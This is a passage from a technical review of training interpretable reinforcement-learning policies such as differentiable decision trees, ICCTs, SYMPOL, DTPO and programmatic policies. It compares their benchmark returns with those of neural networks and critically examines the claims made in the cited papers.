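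| Policy | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| The same, converted | 499.5 | −88.0 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| The same, converted | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |

The conversion loss was negligible for the CartPole tree but 186 points for the Lunar Lander tree. The StarCraft II rule list lost nearly all of its return.

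The converted wildfire tree did much better than the network and is easy to understand. It uses only how far the fires are to the north and west, and it never selects a move south or east. In this simulation, fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest.

The networks were weak baselines, though. Silva and colleagues tried several depths and reported the best. On CartPole and Lunar Lander, the best network had no hidden layers, which makes it a linear policy. Where there were hidden layers, they were only as wide as the input, which meant six units for the wildfire task. None of the Lunar Lander policies came near 200, the score that counts as solving the task.

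### Converting the tree at every training step

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) avoided the conversion loss by making their interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs), whose universal-approximation proof came up earlier, hard during training as well. The agent always acts with the hard tree, and a soft version supplies only the gradient.

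Their example is a node with features (2, 3), weights (2, 1) and $b = 1$. A softmax over the sizes of the weights gives 0.73 and 0.27. The hard tree rounds this to 1 and 0, so it uses only the first feature, and the node computes $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$. The sigmoid of 3 is 0.95, which the tree rounds to 1, and the state goes down the true branch. To calculate the gradient, the method ignores both rounding steps. In code, it replaces each soft value $h_{\text{soft}}$ with

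$$h = h_{\text{hard}} + h_{\text{soft}} - \text{stop}(h_{\text{soft}}),$$

where "stop" tells the software to treat its contents as a constant. The value of $h$ is the hard one, but its derivative is the soft one. The second feature therefore still receives a gradient, and if its weight grows past the first, the node switches to testing that feature.

The drawback is that the update differentiates a different function from the one that chooses actions, so it is no longer the true gradient of the return. The convergence theorems for exact gradients do not cover it.

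Each leaf contains a linear rule for each action, such as a steering angle, and training can limit the rule to the $e$ most important features. With $e = 0$ the leaf is a constant. Paleja and colleagues trained the trees with soft actor-critic, a method that reuses old experience. The actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) - \eta \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate, as in TD3, and the second term rewards randomness, which keeps the agent exploring.

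### Six tasks

Two of the tasks are an inverted pendulum and a version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrust. In the other four, the policy drives a simulated car. One of these is to keep to a curving lane, and the other three are to smooth traffic on a one-lane ring, a multi-lane ring and a figure-of-eight road. The table gives the mean return over five seeds. The first two rows are trees that copy a large network. DAgger is an imitation method that also trains the tree on the network's actions in states the tree reaches.

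| Policy | Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | One-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied tree | 155.0 | −285.5 | −359.0 | 123.2 | 503.2 | 831.1 |
| Copied tree, DAgger | 776.6 | 184.7 | 395.2 | 121.5 | 1,249.4 | 1,113.8 |
| Soft tree, constant leaves | 1,000 | 226.4 | 464.7 | 120.9 | 1,248.0 | 1,033.2 |
| The same, converted afterwards | 5.0 | −451.6 | −43,526 | 68.1 | 664.5 | 322.9 |
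| Soft tree, linear leaves | 1,000 | 289.0 | 469.7 | 120.1 | 1,243.8 | 1,010.9 |
| The same, converted afterwards | 84.0 | −126.6 | −39,826 | 97.9 | 639.6 | 245.5 |
| ICCT, constant leaves | 984.0 | 192.4 | 374.2 | 120.5 | 1,271.7 | 1,003.8 |
| ICCT, 1 feature per leaf rule | 1,000 | 190.1 | 437.6 | 121.6 | 1,269.6 | 1,072.4 |
| ICCT, 2 features | 1,000 | 258.4 | 458.5 | 121.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,088.6 |
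| ICCT, 3 features | 1,000 | 275.8 | 448.8 | 120.8 | 1,280.8 | 1,048.7 |
| ICCT, all features, penalty on weights | 1,000 | 265.2 | 465.5 | 121.5 | 1,275.3 | 993.2 |
| ICCT, all features | 1,000 | 300.5 | 476.6 | 120.7 | 1,248.6 | 994.1 |
| Small network | 1,000 | 231.6 | 474.7 | 121.8 | 646.4 | 868.4 |
| Medium network | 1,000 | 288.7 | 467.9 | 121.8 | 1,239.5 | 1,077.7 |
| Large network | 1,000 | 298.5 | 478.2 | 121.7 | 1,011.9 | 1,104.3 |

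Converting a soft tree to a hard one after training ruined its performance on nearly every task. On lane keeping, the return fell from about 465 to −43,526. ICCTs use the same kind of hard tree and never failed this way, which is strong evidence for converting during training.

Performance also depends on how the conversion is done. When Paleja and colleagues replaced their softmax with a common alternative that adds random noise to the choice of feature, the return on Lunar Lander with two features per leaf rule fell from 258.4 to 161.7. It fell further, to 62.3, when they removed the noise and made the tree fully hard.

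### Do the trees match neural networks?

Paleja and colleagues report that their trees, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, match the networks or beat them by up to 33%. Both numbers come from the multi-lane ring. The best tree scored 1,280.8 there, 33% more than the average of the three networks but only 3% more than the medium network. The small and large networks' scores varied greatly between seeds, so their low averages probably reflect some failed runs.

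The parameter comparison uses the large network, which has 83,458 parameters. The medium network has 3,266, about 12 times as many as the best tree's 269. The tree's count excludes the weights that the hard tree doesn't use. Paleja and colleagues sized the medium network to match the trees with those weights included, so the two have about the same number of parameters during training.

The claim of parity also relies on choosing a different tree for each task. Trees whose rules use all the features came first on Lunar Lander, but scored 10% less than the large network on the figure of eight. Trees with two features per rule still do well on the whole for such small policies. They tie with the best network on the pendulum and the one-lane ring, beat it by 3% on the multi-lane ring, and lose to it by 1% on the figure of eight, 4% on lane keeping and 13% on Lunar Lander.

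On the two harder traffic tasks, trees that used all the features in their leaf rules scored lower than trees that used only two features. Adding features cannot increase the representation loss when the number of leaves stays the same, so the drop from 1,088.6 to 994.1 on the figure of eight must come from optimisation or from chance differences between seeds.

Paleja and colleagues also simulated two real highways. On a stretch of Interstate 94, a tree with four leaves and two features per rule had the highest return of all the policies, 910.9, against 907.1 for the best network. The tree made no unsafe lane changes in ten test drives, while the network made 13. But a tree with four leaves and one feature per rule made 30 unsafe lane changes, more than any other policy, so using a tree does not by itself make driving safe. On Interstate 280, two of the six trees clearly outscored all three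 networks.

### Features in the leaves against number of leaves

On Lunar Lander, Paleja and colleagues measured how return changes as the tree gets harder to read. With eight leaves, return rose from 190.1 when each leaf's rule used one feature to 258.4 with two, 275.8 with three and 300.5 with all eight. Increasing the number of leaves from 2 to 32, with two features per rule, helped only slightly.

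The example tree uses one feature per rule. On one of its paths, if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, the tree sets the main engine to 2.1 times the angle plus 0.2, and the side engine to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. This is easy to follow, but trees of this kind averaged 190.1, just under the 200 needed to solve the task.

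When each leaf's linear rule uses all the features, computing an action on Lunar Lander takes three comparisons and 16 multiplications, which is tedious but possible by hand. The multi-lane ring has 66 features, so the same kind of tree needs four comparisons and 132 multiplications. Limiting each rule to two features reduces the multiplications to four. Volunteers in user studies by both groups rated trees as more interpretable than networks, but trees with linear leaves vary greatly in readability.

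In *SPLIT-PO*, a bachelor's thesis, Hellouin de Menibus (2025) had trouble reproducing the results for the sparser trees. The original code would not run, so he rewrote the method. On Lunar Lander, his version scored 107 with one feature per rule and 78 with two, both with very large spreads, while the original scored 190 and 258. With all the features, his version scored 279, close to the original 300.5. He had ten weeks and little time for tuning, so the low scores may be due more to the difficulty of training sparse trees than to the limits of the trees themselves.

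### Learning the shape of the tree

The number of leaves in an ICCT must be set before training starts. Das Gupta, Talvitie and Bowling (2015), in *Policy Tree*, had already grown a tree with policy gradients, without soft nodes. Their tree starts as a single linear softmax policy. After 49,000 episodes of ordinary training, the agent plays another 1,000 with its policy fixed, to evaluate the possible splits. Both new leaves would start with a copy of the old leaf's weights, so a split does not change the policy at first. The method picks the split with the largest gradient, because separate weights should improve the policy fastest there.

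The XOR task shows why this works. A linear rule with zero weights stays at zero because its gradient is exactly zero. If the tree splits the states on $x_1$, the gradient for the weight on $x_2$ is $+1/16$ in the leaf with $x_1 = 0$ and $-1/16$ in the leaf with $x_1 = 1$. These gradients cancel in a shared rule, but with separate weights each leaf can learn a different rule, and the tree can reach a return of 1.

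Das Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four small arcade-style games, with ten runs each. The trees beat the linear policy on all four, while trees with random splits did not, so the extra weights alone don't explain the gain. In one game, the player can hunt monsters only while wearing a power suit, and in 80% of the runs the tree split first on whether the player was wearing it. They did not compare the trees with neural networks, and every leaf has a weight for each feature and action, so the leaves are long. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a greedy method of this kind can never undo a bad split.

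Hellouin de Menibus instead pruned the tree during training. Each node has a trainable switch, and a small penalty applies to switches that stay on. His best Lunar Lander tree shrank to a single leaf and scored 285, against 287 for a network with 69,124 parameters. A tree with one leaf is a linear rule, here with 16 weights and two constants, plus a function that keeps the thrust within its limits. If a linear rule can do this well, matching a network's score on Lunar Lander is weak evidence for the value of trees.

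*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) describes a method that adds and removes leaves. When the return is low and learning has stalled, the method splits a leaf that the agent uses often but whose actions vary little, and it removes leaves that the agent rarely visits. The paper's experiments trained ICCTs with all features in the leaves, using an algorithm related to PPO and three seeds. The "windy" version of Lunar Lander adds strong wind, turbulence and noise in the controls.

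| Policy | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Windy Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (two layers of 16) | 185.3 | 1,000 | 293.8 | 272.1 |
| Larger network | 191.4 | 1,000 | 292.4 | 269.6 |
| Tree trained from scratch | 193.7 | 1,000 | 287.8 | 247.5 |
| Tree that starts as a copy of a network | 195.4 | 1,000 | 298.2 | 258.7 |

The trees perform about as well as the small network on the three easier tasks, with 20 to 56 parameters when trained from scratch. On the windy task, the tree trained from scratch scores 25 points lower than the small network. Hirota and colleagues suspect that linear leaves are too simple for this task. That can explain only part of the gap, because the tree with a head start has the same kind of leaves and recovers 11 of the 25 points. That tree also ended up larger, averaging 171 parameters instead of 75, so some of the gain may come from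 the extra leaves.

They were mainly interested in trees that also output a plan of the next ten actions, so that a person can see what the agent is about to do. Plans make the tree much longer. On ordinary Lunar Lander, the number of parameters rises from 50 to 374.

### Leaving the tree soft

Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, skips the conversion altogether and tries to make the soft tree easier to read. A term in the training objective rewards nodes that put most of their weight on a few features. If $\rho_j$ is feature $j$'s share of the absolute weights in a node with $d$ features, the node's concentration is

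$$C = \frac{\sum_j \rho_j^2 - 1/d}{1 - 1/d},$$

which is 0 when all features have equal weight and 1 when only one counts. In a PPO actor for CartPole, the average concentration rose from 0.13 to 0.72. For a single node, that is like going from 2.9 equally weighted features to 1.3. In a simplified Pac-Man game it rose from 0.04 to 0.72. The tree succeeded in every final test episode on both tasks, though Yang ran only two seeds for each.

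A high concentration does not guarantee that the other features can be ignored. Node 1 in the MountainCar example has a weight of 2 on position and 100 on velocity, for a concentration of 0.92. Yet in the state where conversion changed the action, position contributed −1 to the sum and velocity −0.9. The measure makes sense only if all the features have a similar range. Since the tree stays soft, a person working out an action must also still add up the contributions of every leaf.

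## Training experiments with hard decision trees

The most readable kind of tree compares one feature with a threshold at each node and has a single action at each leaf. ICCTs stay hard throughout training, but their best results mostly needed a linear rule in each leaf. Two other methods train the simpler kind of tree directly. SYMPOL, from Marton and colleagues, replaces the missing gradient with an approximate one. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, by Vos and Verwer, introduces DTPO (decision tree policy optimization), which fits a new tree to each batch of experience and never differentiates the tree. Both methods use a neural network as the critic.

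### A tree written as two matrices

SYMPOL stores a tree of depth $d$ as two matrices, each with a row for each of the $2^d-1$ nodes and a column for each feature. The first matrix contains scores, and each node tests the feature with the highest score in its row. The second contains thresholds, including those for features the node isn't testing, so a node that switches from testing velocity to testing position already has a threshold suited to position.

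Let $\iota$ be a node's row of scores after a "hardmax", which sets the highest score to 1 and the others to 0, and let $\tau$ be its row of thresholds. The node computes

$$n(s) = \text{round}\big(\sigma(\iota \cdot s - \iota \cdot \tau)\big),$$

which is 1 if the chosen feature is above its threshold and 0 if it is below. Multiplying the values of $n$ or $1-n$ along a path gives 1 for the leaf that the state reaches and 0 for all the others. These matrices describe an ordinary hard tree at every moment of training.

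Like ICCTs, SYMPOL uses a straight-through gradient, which leaves the rounding and the hardmax out of the gradient calculation. For example, the earlier rule pushes right with probability 0.9 if $v > \tau$ and 0.1 otherwise. With a recorded velocity of 0.02 and $\tau = 0.01$, the true derivative of this probability with respect to $\tau$ is zero, but the straight-through derivative is $-0.8 \times \sigma'(0.01)$, or about −0.2. If pushing right turned out well, the update lowers $\tau$, so the car will push right in more states.

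### When the substitute gradient is wrong

A straight-through gradient can also move the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose that pushing right is worth one point more than pushing left when $v$ is positive and one point less when it is negative. The best threshold is then 0, so if $\tau$ starts at 0.01, it should fall. But MountainCar's velocities are so small that, unless they are rescaled, the sigmoid has a slope of about 0.25 in every state. Every recorded step therefore affects $\tau$ about equally, however far its velocity is from the threshold. If 60% of the steps have negative velocities, the update raises $\tau$. The true gradient of the expected return depends only on states right at the threshold.

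In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) demonstrated this kind of error on a prediction task with a known answer. They copied an oblique tree of depth 5 and retrained only the two weights in its top node, starting from (0.25, 0.25). The correct weights were (−0.55, 0.45). With a straight-through gradient, training settled on the wrong weights. Training made steady progress when they blended the outputs of the two highest-scoring leaves and used the exact gradient of the blend.

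### Keeping the training stable

Trees are also harder to train than networks because one change near the top can affect everything below it. In a tree of depth 7, the top node sends each state to one of two groups of 64 leaves. If that node switches to another feature, many states end up in leaves that training had adjusted for different states. The damaged policy then collects the next batch of experience, and training on it can make the error worse.

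Marton and colleagues made three changes to limit this:

- The agent collects more experience before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the starting amount. A bad pendulum policy just keeps falling over, so a small sample is enough early on, while a better policy produces longer and more varied episodes.
- The number of steps averaged in each gradient grows at the same rate. Small batches at the start give noisy gradients, which help the tree to try different splits, and large batches later make the updates more reliable.
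- Weight decay shrinks the feature scores and leaf values slightly at every update. If one feature has a score of 5 and another 1, shrinking both by 10% reduces the gap from 4 to 3.6, so it becomes easier for the node to switch. The thresholds do not decay, because a threshold near zero is no better than any other.

They then removed each change in turn, and in another test gave the critic the same architecture as the actor. Each score is the average of 25 test episodes, five from each of five training runs. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line. In this version of MountainCar, the agent chooses how hard to push.

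| Version | CartPole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 500 | −79.9 | −57.4 | 94.3 | −323.3 |
| Same architecture for actor and critic | 135.6 | −196.4 | −276.8 | −552.4 | −1,219.4 |
| Fixed amount of experience per update | 456.1 | −92.0 | −178.2 | −144.1 | −434.4 |
| Fixed batch size | 498.8 | −81.7 | −320.7 | −1,818.8 | −434.4 |
| No weight decay | 416.1 | −78.3 | −97.3 | 0 | −393.5 |

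The critic matters most overall, which supports the earlier argument for giving it all the capacity it needs. The other changes matter little on Acrobot but a great deal on MountainCar, where the agent gets a reward only at the flag and a small change in the policy can lose it. (The identical Pendulum scores in two rows may be a copying error.)

SYMPOL also works with A2C, an older actor-critic method without PPO's clipping. It still scored 500 on CartPole, but its score dropped to −502 on Pendulum and 58 on MountainCar. The neural network also did poorly on MountainCar with A2C, scoring 0.

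### SYMPOL against neural networks

Marton and colleagues trained the trees and the networks for a million steps per task and tried 60 combinations of settings for each. The last five tasks in the table are small grid worlds in which the agent sees only a three-by-three block of squares that extends ahead and to either side but not behind it.

| Task | SYMPOL | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
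| Acrobot | −80 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous force | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −191 |
| Empty room | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| Door and key | 0.959 | 0.963 |
| Gap in lava, small grid | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Gap in lava, larger grid | 0.953 | 0.760 |
| Lava strips | 0.939 | 0.951 |

The trees match the networks or come close on seven of the ten tasks. They clearly beat the network only on the larger lava grid, probably more because of how the network's training went than because of any advantage of trees. The network's average of 0.760 there is what a policy would get by earning 0.95 in 20 of the 25 test episodes and nothing in the other five, which could happen if one of the five training runs failed.

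Marton and colleagues suggest that trees suit the grid worlds because the inputs are categories. A single node can test whether there is lava in front, for example. They say the method may be less suitable for tasks governed by physical relationships, where the right action often depends on a combination of features. The linear MountainCar rule given earlier switches from pushing left to pushing right at a velocity of −0.040 when the car is at $x = -1.2$ and at 0.036 when it is at $x = 0.5$. An oblique tree can represent this sloping boundary with one test, but a tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate it in steps, using many tests.

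This may explain much of the 298-point gap on Lunar Lander, though nobody has calculated the best possible return for a tree of this size. On Pendulum, a soft tree that was not converted to a hard one scored −310, hardly better than SYMPOL's −323, so keeping the tree hard barely lowered the return there. On Lunar Lander, the soft tree scored −124, worse than the hard one.

Every SYMPOL tree starts with 127 tests and 128 leaves. After training, pruning removes tests whose answer is already certain, such as "$x \le 0.6$" on a branch where $x \le 0.5$. On the first five tasks, the pruned trees had 50.5 nodes on average, or about 25 tests and 26 leaves. Task averages ranged from 23.4 nodes for MountainCar to 78.6 for Acrobot.

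The MountainCar tree pushes left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive. It mostly uses the position to set how hard it pushes, which saves fuel. The tree follows the same strategy as the linear rule and scores one point less than the network.

Other trees are larger than they need to be. In one CartPole tree with 59 nodes, the upper levels test the pole's angle and angular velocity, but many of the lower tests check the cart's position, which the agent doesn't need to get a perfect score. The training objective doesn't reward smaller trees, so tests that don't affect the return can remain.

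### Fitting a new tree to shifted targets

DTPO uses the policy gradient to calculate how each recorded action probability should change, then fits a new tree to the changed probabilities. It takes derivatives only with respect to the probabilities. An ordinary algorithm for fitting regression trees (trees that predict numbers) chooses the thresholds.

Training starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and then repeats these steps:

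1. The agent follows the current tree for 10,000 steps, and the critic helps to estimate the advantage of each action it took.
2. For each step, DTPO moves the logarithms of the action probabilities along the gradient and converts the result back into probabilities. These are the targets.
3. It fits a new tree with at most 16 leaves to the targets and keeps it if the objective improves. Otherwise it keeps the old tree.
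4. Every ten rounds, it makes a copy of the tree that always takes the most likely action in each leaf and tests the copy.

Always taking the most likely action can ruin a good random policy, as in the corridor with swapped controls. DTPO does not prevent this loss, but it tests trees after making this change and, at the end, outputs the one with the highest return.

The objective for one recorded step is

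$$L(l) = \frac{\text{softmax}(l)_{a_t}}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\hat{A}_t,$$

where $l$ holds the log-probabilities of the actions. This is PPO's ratio times the advantage. The clipping is unnecessary because DTPO makes only one update per batch.

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with probability 0.5, and takes the first, which has an advantage of +1. Both log-probabilities are −0.69. The gradient is $(1/0.5) \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ for the action taken and −0.5 for the other. With a step size of 1, the new values are −0.19 and −1.19, which the softmax turns into target probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. With an advantage of −1, the target for the action taken would have been 0.27.

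Here is a made-up batch of four steps from MountainCar, again with only two actions:

| Velocity | Action | Advantage | Target for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | Right | −1 | 0.27 |
| −0.01 | Left | +1 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | Right | +1 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | Left | −1 | 0.73 |

The fitting algorithm tries different thresholds for each feature and picks the split that leaves the smallest squared error. Splitting at $v = 0$ separates the targets perfectly. The new tree has two leaves, which push right with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. The algorithm found the threshold without differentiating with respect to it. Real batches are noisier, so the leaf probabilities usually change less. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates a first split that moves the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.60 on one side and 0.42 on the other.

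The fitting algorithm is greedy within each round because it chooses the top split before evaluating the ones below. It starts again in the next round, so DTPO can replace a bad top split, unlike a method that only adds splits.

### DTPO against neural networks

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with two kinds of neural policy on 17 tasks: policies trained with PPO, and a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a lookup table. The results table gives mean undiscounted returns over three training runs for 13 of the tasks. Most are versions of the tasks for which they had earlier searched for the best small tree. "Swing-up" is CartPole with the pole hanging down at the start. In this version of the pendulum task, the agent can only apply full torque to the left or right.

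| Task | DTPO, up to 16 leaves | PPO network | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 493.8 | 492.6 | 305.6 |
| Acrobot | −85.4 | −79.2 | −65.8 |
| CartPole swing-up | 413.6 | 517.1 | 599.1 |
| Pendulum | −628.5 | −149.3 | −153.8 |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Inventory | 8,606 | 10,153 | 9,658 |
| 3D navigation (made easier) | 49.3 | 53.2 | 0 |
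| Tic-tac-toe | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Tiger and antelope | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Traffic lights | 26.3 | −37.2 | 29.8 |
| XOR | 1,000 | 487.9 | 996.7 |

DTPO beat the PPO network on five of the 17 tasks and tied on one. Some of those wins were against networks that performed poorly. On XOR, the PPO network did no better than guessing, and on traffic lights it had a negative return. Compared with whichever network was better on each task, DTPO was level or ahead on only three: CartPole, XOR, and the tiger and antelope game.

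How much of the lost return is due to the limit of 16 leaves? For several tasks the answer is very little. A full tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, and the best tree of that depth loses only 0.02 of the possible return on the 8×8 frozen lake, on the scale where a random policy scores 0. DTPO reached about half the networks' score there. In the inventory task, a tree of depth 2 loses nothing, yet DTPO scored 15% less than the PPO network. (The searches for the best tree measured discounted return, so the numbers are not exactly comparable.)

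On Pendulum, DTPO scored 479 points less than the PPO network. A tree with at most 16 leaves that copied a network averaged −207, so good trees of this size exist. At least 421 of the 479 points were therefore lost because DTPO failed to find a better tree. Vos and Verwer say that DTPO gets stuck in local optima, as other policy-gradient methods do, and suggest more exploration as a remedy.

### How many leaves a task needs

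In a second experiment, Vos and Verwer trained trees both with DTPO and by copying a network. They varied the maximum number of leaves and took the best of six runs for each size. Trees needed 4 leaves for near-optimal returns on CartPole, 8 on the 4×4 frozen lake and 16 on Pendulum. For CartPole swing-up, they give 64 leaves in the text but at least 128 in a chart caption. Both numbers are far above the 16 leaves in the main comparison, so part of DTPO's low score on this task is probably representation loss.

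A tree with 128 leaves has 127 tests. It is much smaller than the PPO network, which has thousands of parameters, but it is still too large for a person to understand as a whole.

The CartPole tree is small enough to read in full. It first tests which way the pole is turning, then which way it is leaning:

- If the pole is turning left and leaning left, push left. This moves the cart under the pole and swings the pole back to the right.
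- If it is turning right and leaning right, push right.
- If it is turning one way and leaning the other, push towards the side it is leaning to.

Taken literally, these rules all amount to "push towards the side the pole is leaning to", which needs only one test, but the tree has three. Vos and Verwer describe the tree's two branches as almost equal, so the test of angular velocity must affect the policy only through the small difference between them, which the summary in words leaves out. Even with only four leaves, one has to read the numbers in the tree to know exactly what the policy does.

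For swing-up, Vos and Verwer printed a larger tree, trained with a limit of 32 leaves. Its top tests divide the track into three regions. If the cart is far to the left, the policy pushes it right, except when the cart is moving left and the pole is leaning far left and still turning that way. In that case it pushes left to stop the pole from falling. The rules at the right-hand end are the mirror image, although training did not require symmetry. Vos and Verwer did not try to explain the middle region, where the policy has to get the pole upright and keep it there.

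### The cost in experience

DTPO used about 15 million steps per task in the main comparison, while the networks used 10 million. (SYMPOL used only one million per task, but the tasks and settings differ too much for a direct comparison.) DTPO needs more steps because it discards the old tree in each round and fits a new one to the latest batch alone, whereas a network keeps what it has learned in its weights and changes them a little at a time. If the pole never leans far to one side in that batch, the new tree has no targets for such states, and what the old tree did there can be lost. Vos and Verwer therefore needed batches of 10,000 steps, and they found that 50,000 could help on more complex tasks.

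In simulation, this takes little time. DTPO took a median of 0.6 hours on CartPole, compared with 1.3 hours for the PPO network. SYMPOL's running time was close to a network's, at about 29 seconds per million steps against 24. On a real machine making 50 decisions per second, 15 million steps would take three and a half days of continuous operation, not counting the time to reset the machine after each fall.

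### Who decides the shape of the tree

Kohler and colleagues classify DTPO and SYMPOL as methods that require the designer to fix the tree's structure before training, and they criticize such methods for being unable to adapt the tree's size to the task. The classification is accurate for SYMPOL, which starts with a full tree of a given depth and can only shrink it by pruning. With DTPO, however, the designer sets a maximum number of leaves, and each new fit determines the structure within that limit. The criticism therefore applies only partly to DTPO, which can use fewer leaves than the limit but has no reward for doing so.

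*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that controls tree size more directly, using Q-learning instead of a policy gradient. The tree starts as one leaf that stores an estimated return for each action, and each leaf also keeps estimates for the splits it might make. The method splits a leaf only if the expected gain in return, weighted by how often the agent visits the leaf, is above a threshold. The threshold falls slowly until a split occurs, then jumps back up to give the new leaves time to improve their estimates.

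In a task where a robot has to drive around obstacles to a goal, Roth and colleagues' method produced trees that averaged 20.2 nodes and a reward of −18.6. An older tree method, which split leaves to make its return estimates more accurate, needed 194.2 nodes and scored −75.7. With settings chosen for small size, the new method's trees had seven nodes, and nine of the ten runs still averaged −18.8. Roth and colleagues did not compare the trees with a neural policy. One of the robot's actions was "move directly towards the goal", which may also have made the task easier. The method cannot undo a split once it has made one.

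### Oblique trees with an exact gradient

Later work extended both approaches. Kaptein (2025) adapted DTPO to continuous actions, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL alongside the earlier method for training prediction trees from which it was developed. DTSemNet, by Panda and colleagues, gives the largest improvement in return. It does not need a straight-through gradient when the agent chooses from a list of actions, but it requires oblique trees.

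Every leaf has a score. Let $z_i$ be the weighted sum at node $i$, where a positive value means "true". A leaf's score is the sum of $|z_i|$ over all nodes in the tree, minus $|z_i|$ for each node on the leaf's path where the state goes the other way. Only the leaf that the state reaches has nothing subtracted, so it always has the highest score.

The two-node MountainCar tree from the discussion of soft trees shows how this works. At $x = -0.5$ and $v = -0.009$, its sums were −0.9 and 1.55, whose absolute values total 2.45. The first test is therefore false and the second is true. Leaf A requires the first test to be true, so it scores $2.45 - 0.9 = 1.55$. Leaf B requires "false" and then "true", which matches both results, so it scores the full 2.45. Leaf C requires "false" twice, so it scores $2.45 - 1.55 = 0.9$. If A and C push right and B pushes left, each action takes the score of its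 best leaf, which is 1.55 for right and 2.45 for left. A softmax then gives left a probability of 0.71. This probability changes smoothly with the weights in node 1, so PPO can use the exact gradient. The most likely action is always the one the hard tree would choose.

While the agent is exploring, its action probabilities vary within a leaf and approach 50% near the boundary between the two actions, so it does not behave like a hard tree. Like any softmax policy, it could still lose some return when it stops choosing at random.

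With continuous actions, each leaf contains a linear rule, and the exact method no longer works. Panda and colleagues instead blend the rules of the four highest-scoring leaves during each update, then reduce the number to one. The agent always uses a single leaf when it acts.

The table compares their trees with oblique trees trained by straight-through gradients and with networks that have about the same number of parameters. Each score is the average of five training runs. "Zerglings" is a small StarCraft II task in which the agent must find and destroy enemy units, and the bipedal walker is a two-legged robot.

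| Task | Depth | DTSemNet | Straight-through oblique tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 4 | −82.5 | −83.1 | −84 |
| Lunar Lander | 5 | 252.5 | 183.6 | 245 |
| Zerglings | 6 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 4 | 282.5 | 267.9 | 276.1 |
| Bipedal walker | 7 (8 for straight-through) | 325.4 | 244.5 | 315.3 |

On ordinary Lunar Lander, both kinds of tree have the same depth and the same kind of test, so they have the same representation loss. The 69-point difference therefore comes from training and is good evidence that straight-through gradients reduce return. But the type of test seems to matter more. Panda and colleagues also trained an ICCT of the same depth, which tests one feature at a time, and it scored −85. SYMPOL's deeper trees scored −57. The oblique tree scored about 240 points more than SYMPOL, even though all three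 methods use straight-through gradients.

The continuous version of Lunar Lander is a weaker test of trees, because a single linear rule had already scored 285 on it in Hellouin de Menibus's experiments.

The trees with higher returns are harder to read. The Lunar Lander tree has 31 nodes with eight weights and a constant in each, or 279 numbers. A person would need about 40 multiplications to work out one action, while a SYMPOL tree requires at most seven comparisons. The tree for the bipedal walker contains 127 weighted sums, and each of its 128 leaves has a linear rule for each of four motors, for a total of almost 16,000 numbers.

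## Training experiments with programs, logical rules and formulas

The leaves of the trees so far contain a constant action or a linear rule. Programs and formulas can use other building blocks, such as a ready-made controller, a scheduling rule or a sine function, so a policy that would need a large tree may fit in a few lines. The way the blocks fit together has to be chosen during training, and that choice has no gradient of its own. Early methods used a neural policy to get around this. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) searches for a program that imitates a trained network, and *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) alternates between gradient steps and imitation.

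### Choosing a program by gradient

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, train programs with no network to copy. Their programs follow a small grammar:

$$E ::= C \;\mid\; \text{if } B \text{ then } C \text{ else } E, \qquad B ::= w\cdot s + b > 0.$$

$E$ is a program, $B$ is a test and $C$ is a controller, which in the simplest case is a constant or a linear rule. A program of this kind is a rule list, like those of Silva and colleagues, except that its tests are weighted sums and training chooses its length. This is the program that Qiu and Zhu's method learned for MountainCar with a continuous force:

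- If $0.1x + 128.1v + 0.88 > 0$, push with a force of 0.92.
- Otherwise, push with a force of −0.95.

The method trains all programs up to a maximum depth at once. Wherever the grammar allows a choice, a softmax gives each option a weight, and the policy takes the weighted average of the options' outputs. Suppose one option, with weight 0.3, always pushes with a force of 0.1, and the other, with weight 0.7, is the two-branch program above. If that program's force in the current state is −0.67, the combined force is $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times (-0.67) = -0.44$. If the agent tries a stronger push to the left and it turns out well, the gradient shifts weight towards the two-branch program.

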